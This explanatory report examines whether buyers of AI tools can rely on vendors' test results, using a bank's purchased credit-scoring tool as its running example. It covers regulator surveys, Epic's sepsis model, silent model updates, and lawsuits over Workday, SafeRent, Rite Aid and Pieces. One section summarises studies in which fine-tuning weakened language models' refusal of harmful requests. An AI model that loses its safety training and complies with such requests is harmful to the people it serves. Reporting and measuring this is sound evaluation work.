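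The fourth edition, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026, does separate in-house from third-party systems. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% said the same of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. Respondents were answering their own regulators, so they had little reason to exaggerate their ignorance, which makes the admission more believable than a claim of diligence would be.

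Relying on a contract makes sense only if the vendor has promised something, and few of the AI vendor contracts Mack analysed warranted that the product would work as documented.

A bank can test a model without understanding it deeply. The bank in the example could compare the scoring tool's results with past repayments while knowing nothing about how the tool works. There is less survey data on testing. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part in the 2026 survey and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Of those 105, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Writing a policy takes less work than running tests, but a bank would need the tests to find a problem with seasonal earners.

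The difficulties that firms reported are consistent with this. According to Wraight, 54% had trouble applying model risk principles to vendors' models, 49% had trouble overseeing systems that third parties provided or materially influenced, and 34% called limited transparency a major constraint on buying AI. British supervisors expect many banks to validate their own use of a purchased model, and the 54% figure suggests that this expectation is proving hard to meet.

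Purchased systems have also moved into more important work. Firms rate each system's *materiality*, meaning its impact on areas such as customers, business decisions and the firm's finances. In 2026, third parties supplied 39% of all systems and 53% of the high-materiality ones, up from 35% of high-materiality systems in 2024. About 7% of all systems were rated high in 2026, which works out to roughly 9.5% of purchased systems and 5.4% of those built in-house. In 2024, these two shares were nearly equal. The regulators warn that changes in the respondents and the questions limit comparisons between years.

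Percentages of systems also give more weight to firms that use more AI. The ten firms with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems in 2026, so the figures on materiality, which are percentages of systems, largely reflect the choices of a few big institutions. Each firm counts once in the figures on knowledge and monitoring, so those figures are a better guide to a regional bank.

Evidence on insurers is scarce. Of the 118 respondents to the 2024 survey, 50 were British banks and only 19 were insurers, so a single insurer shifts any percentage for the sector by about five points. Insurance had the highest AI adoption of any sector, at 95% (18 of the 19 firms), and general insurance was among the areas where high-materiality uses were most common.

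### How many products depend on the same few models

In surveys, buyers usually name only their direct supplier. The bank would name the startup as the provider of its scoring tool and might not mention the laboratory. Cen and colleagues tried to use public documents to trace suppliers further up the chain.

Cen and colleagues searched Google month by month for the names of 36 large model makers together with words such as "partnership", "licensing" and "investment". They found more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to process each document twice and list every pair of organisations the document described as connected, with the type and direction of the link. After they merged duplicate names and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained.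 They checked 50 random entries by hand. Forty-five were correct in every respect they examined, and one described a settled deal as a proposal. They could not check the sources for the other four, for instance because the page had disappeared.

Among 1,204 companies connected through AI models, the most connected tenth held 84.6% of the links. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to about 28 companies sharing all the links equally. Links involving training data were less concentrated, with the top tenth holding 71.1%.

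The search method accounts for some of this. Every query named one of the 36 model makers, so the documents were bound to mention those companies more than others. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that this skews their rankings. They also count links rather than sales, so a small trial weighs as much as a contract worth billions. The trend over time is somewhat better evidence, because they searched the same way for every month. Concentration mostly rose after 2023 even as more companies appeared, though growing press interest in the leading laboratories could have contributed.

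The map also shows two-link chains, such as from a laboratory through a startup to a bank. Counting only the supply of goods and services, Cen and colleagues found 852 organisations within two steps downstream of OpenAI and 924 for Anthropic. Not all of them depend on those laboratories' models. If OpenAI supplies Microsoft and Microsoft supplies a bank, the bank is counted even if it buys only spreadsheet software. But the map omits private deals, which probably include most sales by small startups to regional banks.

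Buyers' own answers also suggest that firms depend on a few model providers, and this evidence doesn't rely on that search. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms to list their top three model providers, the three most popular companies made up 44% of all the names in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Actual dependence on large laboratories could be greater, since a firm that buys through a startup may list only the startup. A bank that bought scoring tools from two startups to check each against the other might find that both startups had fine-tuned the same base model and that both tools gave the same fishermen lower scores.

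## Tests of whether a vendor's results hold for the buyer

Many buyers rely on their vendors' assurances. This is justified only if the vendor's or the laboratory's test results still hold once the buyer is using the product. The best evidence on whether they do comes from hospitals, where researchers can compare a model's predictions with what happened to the patients.

### A sepsis model that did worse than its developer reported

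Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic has far more money for testing than the startup in the bank example.

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by June 2021, when Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. They identified sepsis by combining official surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure. By that definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

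Researchers usually rate such a model by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's internal documents put the AUC at 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis.

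Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that their threshold suited a team that wanted to flag more patients. It also said that customers could see the full formula. The choice of threshold does not explain the low AUC, because AUC measures how well the model ranks patients across all possible thresholds. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases. Epic's argument about tuning is stronger, but in making it Epic conceded that its published results did not apply to a hospital that simply switched the model on.

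The two sides also disagreed about what to count as sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which the researchers considered imprecise. A bank could have the same problem if the startup counted a borrower as in default after 90 days without payment and the bank did so after 30.

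Epic's model also fell short of the company's figures at hospitals outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model could reach Epic's figures at some hospitals, but a buyer could not have known in advance whether its own hospital was one of them.

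A later Michigan study found that the model's apparent accuracy also depended on when researchers tested it. It was 87% over the whole hospital stay but only 53% before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the early result to a coin toss and suggests that the model was picking up on doctors' suspicions. The bank should likewise make sure that the startup tested its tool only on information available before the lender made its decision.

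A model with a poor AUC can still be useful. A 2021 study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found that patients got antibiotics faster with Epic's warning system (Siwicki, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). Hospitals need the alerts to improve care, and that depends on their staff as well as the model.

### The redesigned model and two startups' products

Epic began developing a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also train it on their own past patients' records, so no single accuracy figure can describe it.

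*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found that it beat the old one at every site. The table shows how much the results still varied.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
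| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's own range for the new model was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide to how well it ranks patients, but they didn't show where a hospital should set its alert threshold. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues could not determine how the model performs without local training, because all four health systems had trained it locally. They also ran the test while staff were seeing the alerts, and those alerts may have prompted some of the blood cultures and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis.

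Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by running the model silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system. The model scored patients in 198,494 visits, but no clinician saw the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

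The emergency department sent patients home after about two-thirds of those visits, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients the department admitted. A lender's test results could be inflated in the same way if most of the applicants were obviously safe or obviously not. The bank should ask how well the tool ranks borderline applicants, because those are the cases where a loan officer needs help.

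There is less evidence on startups' products. Bayesian Health sells a sepsis warning system that was developed at Johns Hopkins University and cleared by the FDA in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a 2022 study of more than 764,000 visits found that patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the system's alerts. Part of that difference may be due to which alerts clinicians chose to act on.

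The FDA based its clearance on a smaller study of 7,732 visits at four hospitals. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, a summary of FDA data, lists a target of flagging at least 80% of sepsis cases, even at the bottom of the margin of error. The device flagged 79.4%, with a margin from 74.2% to 84.6%. It comfortably met the equivalent target for patients without sepsis. If the summary is accurate, the FDA cleared a device that missed one of its stated targets, perhaps for good reasons, and a hospital that looked only at the clearance would not know this.

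Another company, Prenosis, sells the Sepsis ImmunoScore. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* reports an AUC of 0.82 over 6,027 visits to seven hospitals, with little change between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025. This is encouraging for small vendors because it suggests some results carry over between hospitals. But more than a third of these patients had sepsis, compared with 2% to 7% in the study of Epic's new model, so a hospital could not use the result to predict how many false alarms it would get if it screened everyone.

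### What fine-tuning does to safety training

AI laboratories train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with poisoning someone. This *safety training* matters little for a tool that returns a credit score, but it matters a great deal for a chatbot that advises borrowers. If the startup built such a chatbot on the same base model, it might assume that the laboratory's safety results still applied after fine-tuning.

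Research has cast doubt on that assumption since 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model on ordinary, harmless material. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), both models then gave more harmful answers.

Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada ran similar experiments on two newer small models. They fine-tuned each on two harmless collections of questions and answers, then made 440 unsafe requests. In every case, the fine-tuned model complied substantially more often than the original. The increase was much smaller when they fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the new content causes most of it. One model complied with 73% or 82% of requests depending only on the random settings of the training run,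 so a vendor that tests one run may get a lucky result.

Medical models from the same family can differ greatly in safety, depending on who developed them. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous but medically plausible questions and tested 15 models on them. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions. Three medical models from the same Llama family gave unsafe answers to 4.8%, 23.9% and 61.2%. Fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap, because developers sometimes start from a version without safety training. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relied on the test of Meta's model would be badly misled.

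The worst of the three was UltraMedical. Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that fine-tuning had made UltraMedical safer, while three other medical models had become less safe. The two studies used different questions and may have used different versions of the model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) also found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning can change with the test and with the program that marks the answers.

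Punctuation can affect the result of a safety test. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three small models for healthcare, law and finance. One seemed to have lost most of its safety training. Paramkusham then noticed that the scoring program was counting refusals as harmful answers, because it searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and the model wrote a curly one.

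Once Paramkusham had corrected the error, the losses were modest. Models with safety training complied with about 3 percentage points more harmful requests on average, and one complied with 10 points more after healthcare training. That model also scored 6 to 7 points lower on a truthfulness test after healthcare or finance training, while another scored about 2 points higher after law or finance training. None of the three techniques meant to preserve safety made the models refuse more often, and one usually made the problem worse. These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to the startup's model.

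None of these experiments measured bias in credit scores. But fine-tuning can affect any part of a model's behaviour, so the startup has no reason to assume that a laboratory's bias results are any more likely to hold afterwards. The startup needs to test the finished model, over more than one training run, and have a person read some of the answers.

### Updates that nobody announces

A test can also become outdated if the laboratory changes the model, even when the vendor has done nothing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed the public documents of nine model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine gave their models dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way for customers to keep their product on one version. Many customers instead use a general name that the provider redirects to newer models. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name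 "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

Even when the model version is fixed, a provider can change the hidden instructions the model receives, the filters that check its answers, or the rules that decide which computers handle a request. None of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall studied published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one in its safety reports. The study used only public information, so a startup with a good contract may learn more. But the contract may also hinder the startup, since six of the nine providers had terms that restrict testing or competitive use in ways that could discourage outside evaluation.

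Customers can detect some changes to a model themselves. When a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) recorded these probabilities every hour for more than four months at 189 online services from ten providers. It flagged a change whenever the probabilities moved far outside their usual range, and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. The method is cheap, but it cannot show whether a change matters to borrowers.

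Some changes matter a great deal. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. It also cites a fall in the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing, from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change in the version name. Much of that fall came from formatting marks that the model began adding around its code. A person would have ignored them, but a program that ran the code automatically would have failed.

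A newer model is not always safer for a given use. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the medical questions that Li and colleagues wrote, and the later GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 4.1%. Both did better than most of the other models, but a hospital that approved GPT-5.3 should not assume that its approval covers GPT-5.5.

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that buyers set minimum safety and performance standards, test each update against them automatically, and block any update that fails until someone has reviewed it. Blocking an update works only if the old version remains available during the review, which is one reason to negotiate for notice of changes.

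*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple first check: count how often the old and new versions reach different decisions on the same cases. Suppose both versions of the scoring tool recommend approving 700 of 1,000 past applications, but the new version turns down 40 people whom the old one approved and approves 40 whom the old one turned down. The approval rate is the same, but 8% of the decisions have changed. If 30 of the 40 people who lost approval fish or farm for a living, the bank has a problem that it would miss by checking only the approval rate.

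### Parts that pass separately and fail together

Testing each part of a tool separately can also miss faults in how the parts work together. Suppose one component of the scoring tool reads income from account statements and another turns that income into a score. The first reads 97% of statements correctly, and the second performs well when its developers test it with correct incomes. Out of 1,000 applicants, 100 have seasonal earnings, which make their statements look unusual. The first component misreads 30 statements, all from this group. Both components have passed their tests, but the tool uses the wrong income for 30% of seasonal earners.

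Epic's new sepsis model has a similar problem. On Epic's advice, hospitals discard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because these early scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, which had the highest share, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases would catch only about 42% of all cases. The laboratory and the model may both be working normally, but the blood results arrive too late for the model to use.

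Staff are part of the combination too. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to workload and too many alerts as to the model. Adding a safety component can also cause new faults. Li and colleagues tested four filters meant to stop harmful medical answers and found that they prevented some failures but blocked answers erratically and gave patients little safe advice in their place.

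### Which results the bank can inherit

A test result can still hold for the next company in the chain if that company doesn't change what was tested. The laboratory's tests are therefore useful for choosing a base model, but they cannot establish that the finished tool is safe. The table applies this to the scoring tool.

| Test | Can the bank rely on someone else's result? | When to repeat it |
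|---|---|---|
| Checks of training data | Yes, since the bank cannot see the data | When the laboratory or startup adds data |
| General abilities and safety of the base model | Yes, but only for the exact version tested | When the laboratory changes the model |
| Safety and bias after fine-tuning | Yes, if the startup tested the finished tool | After every fine-tuning or change of base model |
| Accuracy for each type of borrower | Only for borrowers like those in the startup's test | With every new version |
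| Accuracy on the bank's own borrowers | No | With every new version, and when the borrowers change |
| The score below which to refuse a loan | No | Whenever the bank repeats the accuracy test |
| How loan officers use the score | No | When the screen, the advice or the staff's duties change |

Only the bank can run the last three tests, although the startup can help. Official approval does not replace them. *ESR Essentials*, advice from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, tells hospitals to test AI tools on their own patients even if the tools have the CE mark that EU law requires for sale.

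### How many loans the bank needs to test

Suppose the startup reports that its tool wrongly gives a low score to 5% of borrowers who go on to repay. To test whether the rate among its own borrowers is as high as 8%, the bank runs the applications for old loans that were repaid in full through the tool and counts the low scores.

If the bank tests too few loans, chance could hide a real problem or suggest one that does not exist. By a common convention, it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a true rate of 8%. For these risks, the standard formula uses the multipliers 1.645 and 0.842:

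*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) ÷ 0.03]² ≈ 383

The 0.03 is the difference the bank wants to detect. The bank might test 400 loans, expecting about 20 low scores if the startup's figure of 5% holds and about 32 if the true rate is 8%. It should investigate if it finds 28 or more.

The 400 loans must come from the group the bank is worried about. If one borrower in ten has seasonal income, a random sample of 383 loans would include only about 38 from seasonal earners. With 38, the error rate among seasonal earners would have to reach about 17% before the bank had an 80% chance of noticing. A random sample would need about 3,830 loans to include 383 seasonal earners, so the bank would do better to pick them out of its records. If 150 seasonal earners a year repay their loans, finding 383 would take about two and a half years of records.

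Testing an update requires a different calculation because the bank is comparing two versions, and both error rates are uncertain. If the bank tested each version on different borrowers, it would need 834 borrowers per version. It would need fewer if it ran both versions on the same loans. Suppose the update introduces errors for 4% of borrowers and corrects them for 1%, which raises the error rate from 5% to 8%. The bank would then need about 342 loans, so the set it collected for the first test would be enough.

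The bank should test each update on a fixed set of cases and also on a fresh one, as *RADE* recommends. The fixed set makes versions easy to compare, and a fresh set of recent loans can show whether the tool still works after fish prices or interest rates change.

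## Lawsuits and enforcement actions over purchased AI

Outsiders seldom learn whether anyone tested a purchased model until somebody sues or an authority investigates. Four American cases have left unusually detailed public records. Two are lawsuits by people whom the software scored, and two are actions by authorities. None has ended in a judgment that a tool was faulty. A complaint gives one side's account, which a judge provisionally accepts as true when deciding whether the lawsuit can proceed. A settlement doesn't decide who was right, and the three companies that settled did not admit wrongdoing.

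### A vendor as the employers' agent

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it starting in 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

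American laws against discrimination at work bind employers, their agents and employment agencies. Workday argued that a software vendor is none of these. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024 for lack of supporting facts but let him try again (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Judge Rita Lin allowed the amended complaint to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

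Lin reasoned that an employer makes a company its agent by delegating a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the work. Selling a tool is not enough. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and reject everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's software, by contrast, recommended some candidates and rejected others.

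At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out all graduates of historically Black colleges, while the employers using it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be accused of intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that it seemed nobody would then be liable for it unless the vendor counts as an agent. This reasoning closes an accountability gap in hiring, but it depends on the word "agent" in the employment statutes, so it does not automatically extend to a startup that scores loan applicants.

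Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers. Lin also rejected the claim of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had offered no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate, and knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. His remaining claim was *disparate impact*, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

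The next major ruling came in May 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged forty or over that they could join his age claim. At this stage Mobley only had to make a substantial allegation that a common policy had affected them all, and Workday can later ask Lin to break up the group. Workday objected that employers choose whether to switch on its AI features and that their own preferences might explain any disparity. It also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so notices might invite hundreds of millions of people to join. Lin replied that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question common to the whole group, and that the group's size was no reason not to notify its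 members.

### Bias tests that outsiders cannot see

Workday had tested one of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, for bias. The feature rates how well the skills in an application match those in a job posting, from "strong" to "low". The applicants suing Workday may never see the test results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, report that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on 29 May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Beeler also held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a published fact sheet.

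The ruling also creates a problem for buyers. Workday limited the test results to people who needed them for legal advice, according to a company statement quoted by the law firm Houston Harbaugh. Sharing privileged material with outsiders can end the privilege, so a vendor that tests under its lawyers' direction has a reason not to show its customers what it found. A buyer that can't see the results has little reason to rely on a vendor's assurance that it tests for bias, but it could ask for a separate test made for customers from the start.

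Workday's contracts created another obstacle. Under its standard agreement, customers own the data they enter, as CDF Labor Law (2026) notes, and Workday may not look at applicants' confidential data without a court order. In 2025 Lin thought the court-order exception would probably give Workday enough access to identify whom to notify. A year later Beeler held that the exception did not give Workday legal control of the data, which a court must find before it can order Workday to produce the data as evidence. The applicants had meanwhile demanded data from third parties, some of which told them to ask Workday. Beeler urged everyone to cooperate. Workday did have to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

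The applicants' lawyers may be partly to blame for the slow progress. In January 2026 they were still waiting for documents on bias audits, but Lin wrote in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months.

Lin has since ruled on the law twice more in the applicants' favour. Workday argued that the federal age law protects only employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree. Lin disagreed, and on 6 July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). In June Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Under that law, Workday would be liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable (Maatman,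 Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the two sides were still exchanging evidence in July. Lin had ruled on who can be sued and on what grounds, but not on whether Workday's software disadvantages anyone.

### A tenant score that landlords could not inspect

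SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score from 200 to 800 that estimates how risky an applicant would be as a tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that paid about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan Management Group refused her an apartment because her score was too low. In 2022 she sued both companies. Monica Douglas, whom another landlord had turned down, and a local charity joined her claims against SafeRent.

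*Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023) bases its account of the dispute on the plaintiffs' allegations. SafeRent calculated applicants' scores from credit history, bankruptcies, evictions and similar records, but did not consider housing vouchers. Each landlord chose the minimum score it would accept without knowing how SafeRent weighted these factors, and could not change the formula. The plaintiffs argued that credit history poorly predicts whether a voucher holder's rent will be paid, since a public agency pays much of it directly. They also argued that relying on credit history particularly hurts Black and Hispanic applicants. The median credit score in October 2021 was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

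Kelley does not describe either company testing how well the score worked for voucher holders. SafeRent advertised that applicants with higher scores were generally better tenants. That could be true on average even if the score misjudged everyone with a voucher, just as the bank's tool could be accurate overall and still fail fishing families.

Metropolitan told Louis that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, and that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. But Metropolitan had set the minimum score itself. Another landlord that used SafeRent refused Douglas, then accepted her after she appealed. Metropolitan's refusal to make exceptions therefore seems to have been its own policy rather than a limit of the software.

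SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, did not apply to it. The Justice Department, which was not a party, filed a statement that the Act can cover tenant-screening companies. In July 2023 Judge Kelley dismissed some of the claims against SafeRent but held that the Act applied to it and that the plaintiffs had made a plausible case of disparate impact against both companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*.

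SafeRent then settled for $2.275 million, according to Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that the company admitted no fault and still believes its scores comply with the law. For five years, SafeRent must omit the score and any recommendation based on it from its reports on voucher holders. Landlords that want a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). This gives buyers a small new safety task, which SafeRent has to trust them to do honestly.

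Kelley approved the deal in November 2024. The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) lets the court enforce the settlement for five years after SafeRent confirms that it has changed its practices, so until late 2029 at the earliest. The order ended only the claims against SafeRent, not Louis's claim against Metropolitan.

### A buyer that did not ask about accuracy

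In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition, but not against the two vendors that had sold it the technology. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used it in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other misconduct. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police. According to the FTC's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of one of them.

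The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it or asked either vendor whether anyone else had. One vendor's contract disclaimed any promise about the accuracy or reliability of its facial recognition. The evidence on vendor contracts indicates that such disclaimers are common, but the FTC did not treat this one as a defence. If anything, it weakened Rite Aid's position, because a buyer that has read such a clause knows it cannot rely on the vendor for accuracy.

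The FTC alleged that Rite Aid also failed to track false matches after launch. In one five-day period, the system issued more than 900 alerts for a single enrolled face, in over 130 stores across the country. Nobody could have visited all those stores in that time. Counting the alerts per person each week would have exposed the fault without access to the vendor's model.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had treated consumers unfairly, causing substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. It had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and tell third parties to do the same. If it returned to automated biometric surveillance, it would have to test the system before use and regularly afterwards. Rite Aid said that it fundamentally disagreed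 with the allegations, and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores that it had ended before the investigation began. The company was already in bankruptcy when it settled, and it closed its last stores in October 2025, so the ban now has little practical effect.

### A startup's claimed error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas startup, sells hospitals a generative AI tool that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for clinical staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate", the frequency of seriously false statements in the tool's output, of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, but no court tested that conclusion.

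The attorney general relied on the state's law against deceptive trade practices, so the case concerned what Pieces told its customers. In the September 2024 settlement, Pieces paid no penalty and admitted nothing. For five years, if it advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. The hospitals faced no action, though the attorney general warned that they must consider whether AI products are appropriate and train staff accordingly. The settlement does not describe the hospitals' contracts or any tests the hospitals ran.

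Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its error rate accurately. It also said that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the settlement, which did not mention the safety of its products, and that there was no evidence of risk to the public. Both sides agree that Pieces took measurements but disagree about whether they supported the advertised error rate.

That number is very hard to support. If reviewers check summaries at random and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three divided by the number checked. To establish a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of one person's work. Software could do some of the checking, but the result would leave out any errors the software missed.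 A hospital cannot repeat such a test, but it can ask how many summaries people read and what they counted as severe. Pieces must now answer much the same questions.

### Newer cases in health and lending

Two actions from 2025 targeted the company that dealt with the public. In November a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital system in San Diego, over a tool from the startup Abridge that records consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The patient alleged that Sharp had recorded him without permission and that his notes included a false statement that he had agreed. If the notes were wrong, the error could have come from Abridge's software, the way Sharp set it up, or staff who did not correct the draft. He sued only Sharp, under California privacy law.

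In July the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, which she accused of failing to test its automated lending models for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The case involved no vendor, so it is weak evidence about purchased AI. But the bank in the example could face the same accusation from an American authority if it used the startup's scores without testing them.

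Neither case produced a public dispute between a buyer and a vendor. Companies that want to keep working together have good reason to settle disputes privately, and their contracts may require confidential arbitration. The competing replies about applicant data in Mobley's case are a rare public example of companies directing an injured person elsewhere.

### Why claimants chose the buyer, the vendor or both

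The table compares the four main cases.

| Case | Target | Known testing | Known contract terms | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Vendor | Vendor tested one feature for bias; results privileged | Customers own applicants' data | Rulings on law; no finding of bias |
| *Louis v. SafeRent* | Both | No known test on voucher holders | Not public | Vendor settled |
| Rite Aid | Buyer | None by the buyer, according to the FTC | One vendor promised nothing about accuracy | Buyer settled |
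| Pieces Technologies | Vendor | Vendor measured its error rate; method disputed | Not public | Vendor settled |

Each claimant's choice of target depended largely on the law it could use. The FTC's unfairness case concerned the treatment of shoppers, and Rite Aid's staff had confronted them. Texas used a law against misleading claims, so it pursued the company that had made the claims. The FTC also pursued a vendor on that basis in December 2024, when it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of advertising its product as free of racial and gender bias without evidence. Discrimination law can apply to either the buyer or the vendor, depending on who took part in the decision.

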